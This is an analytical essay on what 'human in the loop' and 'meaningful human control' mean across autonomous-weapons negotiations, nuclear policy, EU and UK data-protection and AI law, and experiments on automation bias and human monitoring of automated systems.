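In April 2013 the British campaign group Article 36 proposed a different test, "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. The group is named after the article of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, that obliges states to review new weapons. British ministers had been assuring Parliament that weapons would always remain under human control, and Article 36 wanted them to explain what kind of control they meant.

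The group argued from two ideas that it thought most people would accept: that no machine should apply force without any human control, and that a person who presses a fire button each time a computer prompts her, without understanding the situation, is not really in control. That person would still count as a human in the loop under Human Rights Watch's 2012 definition, so the proposal was partly an objection to in-the-loop weapons. The group later listed the requirements for control: predictable technology, accurate information for the user, a chance to act in time, and somebody who can be held to account.

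The phrase "individual attacks" was meant to limit how much a single decision could authorise. A commander has some idea of what will happen when she approves a strike on a particular bridge, but little idea when she approves a month of strikes on whatever the weapon recognises as a bridge. An attack in the legal sense can include many shots, however, so even this wording does not necessarily require approval of each one.

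The main argument for the standard concerns responsibility. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026), from a coalition of campaign groups, argues that accountability requires meaningful human control, which people cannot have without a working understanding of the system. According to a transcript published by the United Nations, one delegation in the 2026 talks wanted to keep "human control" in the text because it helps determine who is legally responsible if an autonomous weapon's operation leads to a war crime. States that see no need for new rules reply that the law already puts duties on states and people, not machines. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the talks, described the disagreement this way to ThePrint.

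The United States objected to the word "control" and preferred "judgment". Its diplomats argued that "meaningful human control" was open to very different interpretations and emphasised physical control of the weapon over whether the weapon carried out the commander's intentions. The complaint about vagueness is correct, but it applies equally to "appropriate" in the American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". The choice of noun matters in practice. A commander who sends a munition to search for tanks for six hours exercises judgment at the start, but if she has no way to recall it, it is hard to say that she still controls it by the fifth hour.

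France forbids "lethal autonomous weapons systems" but permits what it calls partially autonomous ones, and insists that a human remain in the decision-making loop. Rear Admiral Vincent Sebastien of the French defence ministry told AFP, in an article carried by Arab News, that a commander always has "appropriate control", and that what this involves depends on how critical the system is and on the operational context. This is close to the American position, although the American government does not speak of a loop. DiNapoli, who wants the Pentagon to drop the loop altogether, thinks American practice already amounts to meaningful human control, applied in a disjointed way.

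### The text that the UN's experts agreed in 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and some other weapons. The parties decide by consensus, so one objection can block a text. On 4 September 2026 their group of governmental experts adopted a set of "elements" for a possible instrument.

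The group first had to describe lethal autonomous weapon systems. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), an article by Aurel Sari on EJIL: Talk!, quotes its description of such a system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target, resulting in loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

The chair stated for the record how the group understood this paragraph, in a session for which the United Nations has published an automatic transcript. He explained that the words "is capable of" apply to everything after them, so the designers' intent and the system's main function do not matter. A weapon that could attack without a person therefore stays in this category even if a person approves every strike.

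He also explained an exception for a "specific group of targets". It covers a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have chosen, such as a particular formation. It does not cover a class of targets within which the system determines what to attack. This distinction is similar to the American one between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. The table applies the 2012 classes and the chair's reading of the 2026 text to four simple cases.

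| Case | Human Rights Watch's 2012 class | UN experts' 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| A program proposes targets and an officer approves each one | In the loop | Not covered, unless the system can also attack without approval |
| An officer picks out four particular vehicles, and a munition finds and attacks them | Probably in the loop | Not covered, if the munition can attack only the vehicles she chose |
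| A munition attacks any tank it finds in a valley, while an operator watches and can stop it | On the loop | Covered |
| The same munition flies without a radio link | Out of the loop | Covered |

Sari thinks the description leaves important questions open, especially for networks. Drafts as late as June 2026 referred to "functionally integrated" components, which would have excluded a weather station that sends useful data to a missile battery, since the battery can fire without it. The final text requires only that the components operate together. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a possible target, a program elsewhere may confirm it, and whichever weapon is nearest may fire. The combination can change from one attack to the next, so nobody may be able to list beforehand which equipment belongs to the weapon system. The chair told delegates that the new wording meant the same thing,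 but Sari doubts it. If he is right, it will also be hard to say who in the network is "operating the system".

The experts set out prohibitions for some weapons that fit the description and conditions for the rest. Under the July draft, states would have to not use a system if they cannot anticipate and limit its effects as the law of war requires, according to a paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026). For other systems, the draft required human judgement and control, with four practical measures to achieve this.

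The drafts called this "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the Americans' term, "judgement", with the campaigners', "control", and adds an adjective that everyone can interpret in their own way. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* reproduces the questions the chair had asked delegates about what the phrase meant, including whether people could sometimes exercise judgement and control indirectly, for instance before the system selected a target. Türkiye answered on the last day, accepting the text on the understanding that references to control and judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant, direct human control in every phase of use. It added that a weapon may perform autonomous functions within limits that a person authorised beforehand. On that interpretation, the tank-hunting munition could be acceptable, depending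 on how tightly the commander had set its limits.

The paragraphs on the human role were among the hardest to settle. With a day and a half left, the chair moved them to an informal evening session, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the automatic transcript of an earlier meeting that week. He had already removed one paragraph because some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. In another, he replaced a requirement to ensure "an understanding", which was difficult to guarantee, with one for something that "can be understood". The difference is considerable for the person who authorises an attack, who may not understand a weapon even if an engineer could.

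Further cuts followed. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, but that Russia and the United States, among others, insisted on weakening provisions that had wide support. The adopted text no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. These properties would have let an operator know what to expect from her weapon, and they resemble the first item on Article 36's list. The text keeps the duty to exercise judgement but includes less about the properties a weapon must have for an operator to exercise it well.

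### The November review conference

The parties held their five-yearly review conference in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, had asked them for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that they instead agreed that the expert group should spend two years working out an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding.

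Most governments wanted more than this. By September, 76 states had supported moving to negotiations, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties. In October, by the ICRC's count, 163 states backed a UN General Assembly committee resolution that called for negotiating an instrument. But the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan for binding rules, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the mandate uses "develop" instead, as the conference's president explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

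Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Both reactions are reasonable. After years of disputing what an autonomous weapon is, states now have a common description and a mandate to write something based on it, but they have no new obligations. Türkiye, which joined the September consensus, said at the time that the group's work should not lead to a binding instrument.

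Even a strong treaty on these lines might miss much of what now happens in war. Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy told AFP that the agenda was "very narrow", because it leaves out programs that generate lists of targets for people to approve. He said that American forces engaged as many as 1,000 targets in a day during the war against Iran earlier in 2026. The label "human in the loop" would apply if one officer approved all 1,000 around the clock, with 86 seconds for each, or if twenty officers were on duty at all times, with almost half an hour for each.

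De Roucy-Rochegonde asked what supervision would ensure that an operator uses her own judgment instead of providing "a rubber stamp for the machine's recommendations". Article 36 had such rubber-stamping in mind in 2013. The UN's description depends on whether a weapon can attack without a person, so it excludes a system that always waits for a click, even if the operator gives the decision little thought.

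### Nuclear weapons

The United States has explicitly committed to keeping a human in the loop for nuclear weapons, a commitment it avoids making for other weapons. In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a periodic statement of nuclear policy, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. In October 2024 the White House made this a rule for government agencies, which may not use AI with the intention of removing a human from the loop for "actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" (quoted in DiNapoli).

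The following month, President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China met in Lima and affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In the defence authorisation act of December 2024, Congress declared it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. These include the checking of communications from those in command and the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear orders requires positive human action.

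These commitments cover different parts of a long process. Satellites and radars detect what may be an attack, and officers assess the signals and warn the President. The President decides. Other officers check that the order is genuine, and crews launch the missiles. The US–China statement covers the decision itself. Congress's declaration covers the safeguards around it, especially those for checking and carrying out orders. The 2022 and 2024 policies are the broadest because they cover both the warning before the decision and the carrying out of the order. A president who decided alone on the basis of a fully automatic alarm would not satisfy them.

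These documents are also the easiest to change, because a later president can rewrite White House policy. The US–China statement is not a treaty and provides no means of inspection. Congress's declaration is law, but it states a policy without prescribing a procedure that an inspector could check.

None of these commitments prohibits AI in nuclear warning systems. A program could examine satellite data and report an attack, and an officer could pass the report on. A missile from another continent takes about half an hour to arrive, so the officer would have a few minutes at most to check it. If she can compare the report with a radar that works independently of the program, she may catch a false alarm. If the same program also interprets the radar, she has no independent check, but the government has still kept its promise to have a human in the loop.

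## Ethics guidelines and laws: the person who makes an automated decision acceptable

In April 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission published voluntary ethics guidelines for "trustworthy AI". The first of their seven requirements was human agency and oversight, and the oversight could come from a human in the loop, on the loop or in command. The binding European rules on automated decisions barely use these phrases, but they often make a decision's legal status depend on what a person did.

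### What the 2019 guidelines meant by the loop

Kramer Levin's *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* and *Human Agency and Oversight* reproduce parts of the group's definitions, which run roughly as follows:

- A human *in the loop* has the "capability for human intervention in every decision cycle of the system".
- A human *on the loop* can intervene during the system's design cycle and monitors its operation.
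- A human *in command* oversees the system's activity as a whole, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and can decide when and how to use it, or not to use it.

The experts added that intervening in every decision cycle is often neither possible nor desirable.

Human Rights Watch's in-the-loop weapon cannot attack without a human command, whereas the experts' 2019 guidelines require only that a human be able to intervene. If a program removes posts from a website by itself while a moderator watches and can halt any removal, she is in the loop under the guidelines but on the loop under the weapons definition.

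"On the loop" also has a different meaning in the 2019 description, which includes work at the design stage. In Human Rights Watch's sense, an operator on the loop of a weapon can override what the weapon is doing. Suppose a hospital buys a program that ranks emergency patients by urgency. A doctor persuades the developers to give chest pain more weight before the program goes into use, then reads a monthly report on its performance. She fits the 2019 description reasonably well, but she cannot step in when the program ranks a patient too low.

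The doctor arguably counts as being on the loop, since her advice affects every patient with chest pain, and a nurse watching the screen might catch only some of the mistakes. But if any design work counted, every program would have a human on the loop, because somebody designed it. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) suggests counting a person who sets limits in advance as on the loop only if she sets them for a particular use of a running system and can revise them after seeing how it behaves. Otherwise, the paper calls setting the limits design. A car's emergency braking is too fast for the driver to correct, but a driver who can adjust its sensitivity, and adjust it again after a false alarm, is on the loop in this sense. The doctor is too, if the hospital will change the ranking when her monthly report shows a problem.

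### Decisions based "solely" on automated processing

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The word "solely" excludes decisions in which a person takes a real part, although the article does not mention a loop.

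The idea is forty years older than the GDPR. A French law of 1978 prohibited courts from using an automated profile of a person's personality, even as one consideration among many, when judging that person's behaviour. Government offices and private companies could use such a profile as long as it was not the sole basis of a decision. The EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive adopted this weaker rule for everyone. Its Article 15 covered decisions based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate a person, for example their creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work. Article 22 of the GDPR replaced it and, as worded, also covers other automated processing.

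Many countries have since copied the rule. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) lists Argentina, Kenya, Mauritius and South Africa among the countries that prohibit solely automated decisions by default, as the GDPR does.

Under the exceptions in Article 22, an organisation may fully automate a significant decision if doing so is necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A human can therefore make an automated decision acceptable by taking part before it is made, so that Article 22 does not apply, or by being available afterwards, as the contract and consent exceptions require.

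Neither arrangement guarantees much. Verfassungsblog (2025) asks what gives human intervention its "legitimating effect", and whether a person's mere presence implies accountability or is largely symbolic. Green objects that a right to intervention afterwards puts the burden on people already harmed by a bad decision, many of whom won't know they can ask for a review or will wait a long time for one.

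The rule can also take a right away from people when a human is added to the process. Suppose a lender's program refuses 400 applications a day. If nobody reviews the refusals, each applicant can ask for a person to reconsider. If the lender hires a clerk to confirm them, she has 72 seconds for each in an eight-hour day. If her involvement still counts as meaningful, the applicants lose that right under Article 22, though the rest of the GDPR still protects them. Wilson and colleagues expect the vast majority of AI systems to fall outside the "solely" automated category, and worry that the public may learn very little about what the people in those systems do.

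### When a person's part is real

European data protection authorities saw this loophole early. Their guidelines on the GDPR, which Green quotes, require oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, also warned that Article 22 still applies to a decision that a human has merely "rubberstamped". The Spanish authority applied this test to the clerk who routinely follows the computer's decisions.

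Green finds three conditions that recur in the official documents that ask for meaningful involvement. The reviewer must have the competence and authority to disagree with the program, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information herself instead of depending on the program's answer. The lender's clerk might have full authority to reverse a refusal and still fail the third condition, because she can't read a file in 72 seconds.

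None of the documents defines "meaningful" precisely. Some of the guidance suggests that regulators should treat decisions as solely automated if reviewers agree with the program too often. The agreement rate is a poor test by itself, since a careful reviewer of a good program will also agree with it nearly always. The test could also lead reviewers to overrule the program just to look independent. If the program is right 98% of the time, a reviewer who overrules it in one case out of ten will be wrong in most of those cases.

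### SCHUFA and the question of who decided

Even a conscientious reviewer may become involved only after the important decision has been made. SCHUFA, a German credit-reference agency, scores how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. After a lender turned her down, one person asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the details secret, and argued that it only supplied information, while its customers made the decisions.

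On that view, nobody owed her an explanation under Article 22. The lender could say that a member of staff had made the decision, and the agency could say that it had not made one. But according to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a consumer loan in almost all cases where the applicant had a low score.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The judges wanted to close a gap in protection, and noted that a lender usually could not explain the score because only the agency knew how it was calculated. Baum and Laux conclude cautiously that producing a credit score can amount to an automated decision.

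The ruling makes it harder for organizations to avoid Article 22 by adding a person at the end of a process. The court did not specify how much a lender must rely on a score to "draw strongly" on it. Lenders who follow the score 99% of the time presumably do, but the answer is less clear for a lender who follows it 70% of the time after properly reviewing each file. Because the court considered how the score affects the lender's decision, the same score could be an automated decision when one bank uses it and only information when another does.

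### The UK's change of 2025

The UK kept its own copy of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and rewrote Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the act, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

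This puts the regulators' test into the statute, but fewer decisions now have to pass it. For most kinds of personal data, the act allows significant decisions without meaningful human involvement if the organisation informs the person and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter restrictions remain for sensitive data, such as information about health or religion. A British lender therefore has less reason than a French one to hire a clerk to approve automated decisions. It may need the clerk more for appeals, where she has a particular complaint to look into.

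### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates the product that the person oversees. It applies its strictest rules to "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Under *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. A provider develops a system and puts it on the market, and a deployer is the organisation that uses it.

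The provider must supply the system in such a way that the overseer can:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice when something is wrong;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or stop it with a "stop" button or something similar that brings it to a safe state.

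Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite evidence against it, or to miss what the automation misses. Article 14 describes only the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. Laws rarely name a psychological weakness of the people they rely on, and it is helpful that this one does. But the duty is modest, since the overseer needs only to be "aware" of the tendency, and experiments suggest that people may still rely too much on a machine after being warned about it.

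The safe-state requirement matters because stopping a system can do harm. A program that sorts job applications does little damage when it halts. If a program that adjusts a patient's breathing machine halted, the patient could die, so its designers have to provide a fallback.

The act requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the oversight measures have to match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. Some measures can be built into the system, while the deployer carries out others. A separate article requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. None of these provisions requires an overseer to review each decision, and Article 14 sets no minimum time for a review or minimum rate for catching mistakes.

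### Two people for a face

A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces in a crowd with a list of wanted people. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify and confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

The word "separately" is important. Suppose the program proposes 100 false matches, and each reviewer wrongly confirms 20% of the false matches she sees. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm about 4 of them (20% of 20%). If the same lookalikes fool both reviewers, they will confirm the same 20. Two reviewers who see the same blurred picture and the same high score from the program will probably both confirm a number in between. That number may be higher if one reviewer can see that the other has already said yes.

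The rule does not apply to police work, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. These are some of the settings in which a false match can harm a person most.

### A gate or a switch

Baum and Laux see Article 22 and Article 14 as different in kind. They compare a human in the loop to a gate, because the process cannot produce a decision without her, and a human on the loop to a switch, because the process runs by itself but she can change the result. On the ten-level automation scale, this is the difference between requiring a human's approval and allowing her to veto.

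Article 22 is usually read as requiring a person to approve each decision, because it concerns decisions made without human involvement. Baum and Laux argue that Article 14 instead requires a way to intervene and someone who is ready and able to use it. They conclude that a well-prepared person who can step in may protect people better than a clerk who must approve every decision but does so without thinking. That is plausible for the lender's 400 refusals. A supervisor who spent the day on the 20 strangest cases would have 24 minutes for each, but she would first need a way to identify them.

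The two-person check is hard to fit into this account. Both people must confirm the match before any action can follow, so either can block it, yet the requirement appears in the article on oversight. Baum and Laux allow one person to hold both roles, but they regard this as a problem for designers. Someone responsible for keeping cases moving may lose the distance needed to judge the process, so they recommend that a second, independent person review the overall pattern of decisions.

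Engineers who turn Article 14 into practical tests have brought the old phrase back. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) lists "human in the loop" among the things to verify, and cites Sheridan for it. Its checks include whether an operator can take control at any time, and whether operators can supervise the system and intervene when necessary. Baum and Laux would classify both as switches, which puts the operator on the loop rather than in it.

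### When the duties start

Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Less than a month before that date, the EU postponed it through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The National Law Review reports that the change took effect on 27 July.

According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the starting date is now 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment, education, migration and biometrics, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products already covered by EU safety law, such as machinery and medical devices. Some systems already on the market also have a grace period. *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* shows that the delay covers the whole section containing Article 14. Until December 2027, a European company that advertises "human oversight"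 of its hiring software may be describing its own policy or preparations, but not compliance with a duty already in force.

### Society in the loop

An overseer under Article 14 can stop a system but seldom has any say over its purpose. Rahwan raised this problem in 2017, when he proposed putting "society in the loop".

Rahwan gave two reasons for having a human in the loop of an AI system. The first is that the person can spot and correct misbehaviour. For example, if a credit program rejects an adult because somebody typed the wrong age, a reviewer can notice the error from the applicant's photograph. The second is that the public can hold the person accountable, which gives that person a reason to prevent mistakes. The legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price have since drawn up a longer list of roles. Rahwan thought that having a human in the loop worked where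 everyone shares the same goal, as when a pilot watching an autopilot and the passengers all want the plane to land safely.

Human supervision works less well where people want different things. Software in millions of self-driving cars might reduce the risk to passengers by increasing the risk to pedestrians. A supervisor can check that the cars follow the manufacturer's chosen balance, but she has no special right to choose that balance for everybody. Rahwan compares choosing it to setting a speed limit. A limit of zero would prevent all accidents but make roads useless, so regulators look for a compromise that society will accept and adjust it with experience.

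His formula is "SITL = HITL + Social Contract", where the social contract is an agreement among the people a system affects about which values it should favour when values conflict, and who gains and who loses. Somebody then has to translate that agreement into terms engineers can use, measure what the system does, and report back to the public. In the thermostat example, the public would choose the setting and see the reading, while operators and regulators made the daily corrections.

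Rahwan admits that much of this machinery is missing. Lawyers and ethicists are good at recognising when a principle has been violated, but they do not always express the principle in a form programmers can use. Nor can programmers always describe a system's behaviour clearly enough for a lawyer to judge it. Even "fairness" has several mathematical definitions. To help find out what people want, he and his colleagues built a public survey about moral dilemmas for self-driving cars, which had collected over 30 million decisions when he wrote.

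Those answers are useful evidence about opinion, but they do not make a contract. The people who choose to take such a survey are not a representative sample, and a majority of them might accept a rule that puts most of the risk on other people. They also cannot make a manufacturer follow their answers. Unless the public has that kind of power through elections, courts or regulators, it is in the loop only in the everyday sense of being informed.

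### Forty-one policies

Rahwan thought a single overseer was not enough, and Green questioned whether one could do even the narrower job. He collected 41 documents on human oversight of government algorithms: 23 laws or bills, 8 pieces of official guidance, and 10 documents about particular risk-assessment tools in US criminal justice and child welfare. He sorted them by their main requirement or recommendation.

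| What the document emphasises | Number | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on "solely" automated decisions | 20 | GDPR Article 22 |
| Human discretion | 14 | Canada's directive that a person must make the final decision in high-impact cases |
| "Meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's rule on government use of facial recognition |

The sample is better evidence of how these policies vary than of how common each type is. Green found the documents through searches, news stories and academic papers, and 10 of the 14 in the "discretion" row concern controversial tools that he had singled out beforehand.

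He first argues that people can't do what the policies expect of them. His evidence comes mostly from experiments with reviewers, and he acknowledges that better training and design might improve the results. He also thinks the policies pursue conflicting goals. Governments adopt algorithms to make decisions consistent, then add human discretion to make them flexible. But each time an official departs from the algorithm to suit one person's circumstances, decisions become less consistent.

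The other criticism is that human oversight makes bad tools look acceptable. An agency that doubts an algorithm's accuracy should improve it or stop using it. A rule that allows the algorithm as long as a person makes the final decision lets the agency avoid doing either. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on that person, who had little influence over the design of the tool or the decision to buy it. Green describes how Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for being objective and precise, but called it only a "second opinion" when critics pointed to its limits.

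Green's main legal example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed sentencing judges to consult COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. The court worried about errors, bias and due process, and relied on the judges' discretion to deal with them. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so there is no point in having one that may not change any.

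That catches a real weakness in the court's reasoning, though the contradiction is not quite complete. A court could want a score to change some decisions without settling any of them, as a second doctor's opinion can do with diagnoses. But the court lacked evidence that judges can use a score that way. It ordered that judges receive written warnings about COMPAS. Like the AI Act's provision on automation bias, this relies on a person to correct for a problem because she has been told about it.

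### What Green would do instead

Green proposes "institutional oversight" rather than removing people and letting the algorithms run alone. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to justify it in writing and show by experiment that people can oversee it as planned. The public, or an elected body, would then review the report and could refuse permission.

Some uses would be off limits no matter how accurate the algorithm was. For the rest, Green considers how much individual judgment the decision needs and how far rigorous tests justify trusting the algorithm.

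| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs a lot of discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mostly or only people, with the algorithm helping where research shows a benefit | People alone |
| **Trustworthy algorithm** | Mostly or only the algorithm | Mostly or only people, with the algorithm helping where research shows a benefit |

Green thinks that too much human involvement could make some decisions worse. A rule requiring a human in the loop everywhere would therefore do harm in some cases and give false reassurance in others.

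### Can oversight be designed and tested?

The best reply to Green is that he shows how oversight fails when nobody designs it properly. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, accept that overseers often miss errors and can introduce new ones. They treat oversight as deliberate work, with assigned people, training and tools, and judge it by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe.

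They also spread the work over several people. For example, when a program looks for bleeding in brain scans, a radiologist corrects its reports on individual patients. Someone else studies results over weeks to see whether the program is slowly getting worse, which the radiologist may be unable to notice from her own cases, and can have it retrained. A compliance officer checks that the hospital is following the rules and can demand changes.

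This disagreement is partly about words. Green uses "human oversight" only for a person's judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a particular result. Much of what Gaube and colleagues include would fall under what he calls institutional oversight. Both sides want evidence that the arrangement works, but they differ more on what to do without it. Green would presume that oversight is ineffective and keep the algorithm out of use until the agency proves otherwise.

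Judging oversight by harm can lead to a very different conclusion from counting interventions. Suppose a benefits program decides 1,000 claims and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer corrects 30 of the mistakes but also changes 40 decisions that were right. She has overruled the program 70 times, which looks like independence, but there are now 60 wrong decisions instead of 50. An auditor could confirm that she meets the requirements for training, authority and a stop button without discovering that her review increased the number of errors.

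*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares oversight checklists with experiments in which overseers work with a system while researchers record which errors they catch. Checklists are cheap, but an organisation can pass one without effective oversight. Experiments measure directly how effective the oversight is, but they need specialists, their results may not carry over to another workplace, and nobody knows how often to repeat them as software and staff change. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by running an experiment when a checklist leaves the answer unclear.

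The experiments are expensive because a precise estimate requires many planted errors. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20, her score is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval for her true rate runs from about 56% to 94%. If she catches 160 of 200, the interval narrows to about 74% to 85%. A small company could spend a good deal on the larger test and have to start again after the next software update. Yet without a concrete standard, as Langer and colleagues warn, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company could defend whatever it did as the best option available.

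If these tests succeed, they answer Green's first charge for the system in question, but only part of his second. If a tool's problem is that it makes mistakes, and a reviewer has been shown to catch them, the tool deserves some of the legitimacy her review gives it. But Green also has in mind tools such as police facial recognition, which critics oppose even when it is accurate because of the surveillance it makes possible. He argues that better oversight of such tools would make things worse, because it would be harder to object to using them at all.

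Some of the harms that Article 14 aims to prevent are also hard to include in a test. A researcher can plant a false date of birth in a file and see whether the reviewer finds it. Planting an unfair refusal is harder, because definitions of fairness conflict, and two competent reviewers who read the same file carefully may disagree about whether it was unfair to refuse.

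## Controlled experiments: what people can do when they monitor or approve

Legislators and commanders who put a person in or on the loop usually assume she can still do what she could when she ran the process herself. Smith questioned this in 1967, warning that a pilot might need 15 to 30 seconds to adjust to a loop he had not been controlling. Psychologists have since tested the assumption by giving people an automated aid, making it fail, and counting what they miss.

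### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation takes away what operators need to monitor an automatic system and to take over when it fails. Designers who consider operators unreliable automate whatever they can and leave operators with these two jobs. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was thinking mainly of process plants.

Taking over requires practice. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a novice makes it swing around the target. The difference is largely in gain and timing, which also determine stability in the crossover model. These skills deteriorate most without use, so an operator who has spent years watching may perform like a novice. She gets the controls back when something is already wrong, and if the readings then start to swing, she has to work out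 whether the plant is faulty or she has overcorrected.

The operator also has to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who has to act at once can't prepare this way.

Watching is no easier. Bainbridge cited studies showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can detect problems, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. Having the operator keep a log doesn't ensure attention, because people can write numbers down without noticing what they are. Bainbridge called it "an impossible task" to monitor a computer that was installed because it decides faster and better than the operator. The operator can't check each decision as the computer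 makes it, and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable.

Bainbridge's paper argues from earlier research and industrial experience. Its claim that operators' skills fade without use is especially hard to test in a laboratory, because volunteers who have just learned a task don't have long-practiced skills to lose. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never learn those skills. She suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator practice where that was impossible. On her reasoning, the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice at work.

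### Out of the loop with a hand on the button

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, tested part of this argument by automating a navigation task with an expert system, a program that draws its recommendations from stored rules. They compared five levels of control: people chose without help, received advice, approved the system's choices, could veto them, or left the task entirely to the system. Then the expert system failed and people had to decide for themselves.

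People with poorer situation awareness (their grasp of what was going on) took longer to decide after the failure. How much awareness they lost depended heavily on how much control they had been exercising. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. A person who has to choose a course of action must work out what the facts imply, but a person who receives the program's choice can skip that step.

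"Out of the loop" here refers to a mental state, as it often does in research on drivers. Wilson and colleagues point out that Endsley and Kiris are mainly writing about a loop of information, not of control. According to slides from SA Technologies (2000), Endsley's company, people in this state have trouble detecting a failure and understanding what the system is doing. An officer who must approve every strike, or a supervisor with a stop button, can be out of the loop in this sense even though policy terms would describe the officer as in the loop and the supervisor as on it.

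This gives designers a reason, apart from authority, to prefer approval to a veto, because having to decide may keep a person better informed. That benefit is not guaranteed, since the developers who approved 97% of Claude Code's requests were also deciding, at least formally. The experiment also measured how slowly people recovered within a single laboratory session, which may understate the difficulty for someone whose system last failed three years ago.

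### A hundred events and twelve traps

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who monitored a simulated flight with and without a computer's help. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives a fuller account of what is evidently the same experiment.

Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and four gauges. They pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on the map, and other buttons when a gauge's needle entered the red. There were 100 such events over about 67 minutes. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The experimenters told them that the aid was imperfect but that the map and gauges were always right. The aid failed to announce six events, and on six other occasions it recommended an action inconsistent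 with the instrument readings.

| Type of event | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled properly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 where the aid gave a false instruction | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(Some entries come from subtracting Skitka's other figures.)

The students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, while those without it missed 3%. The students with the aid also followed 65% of the false instructions. Researchers call missing an event an omission error and following a false instruction a commission error, and both are forms of automation bias.

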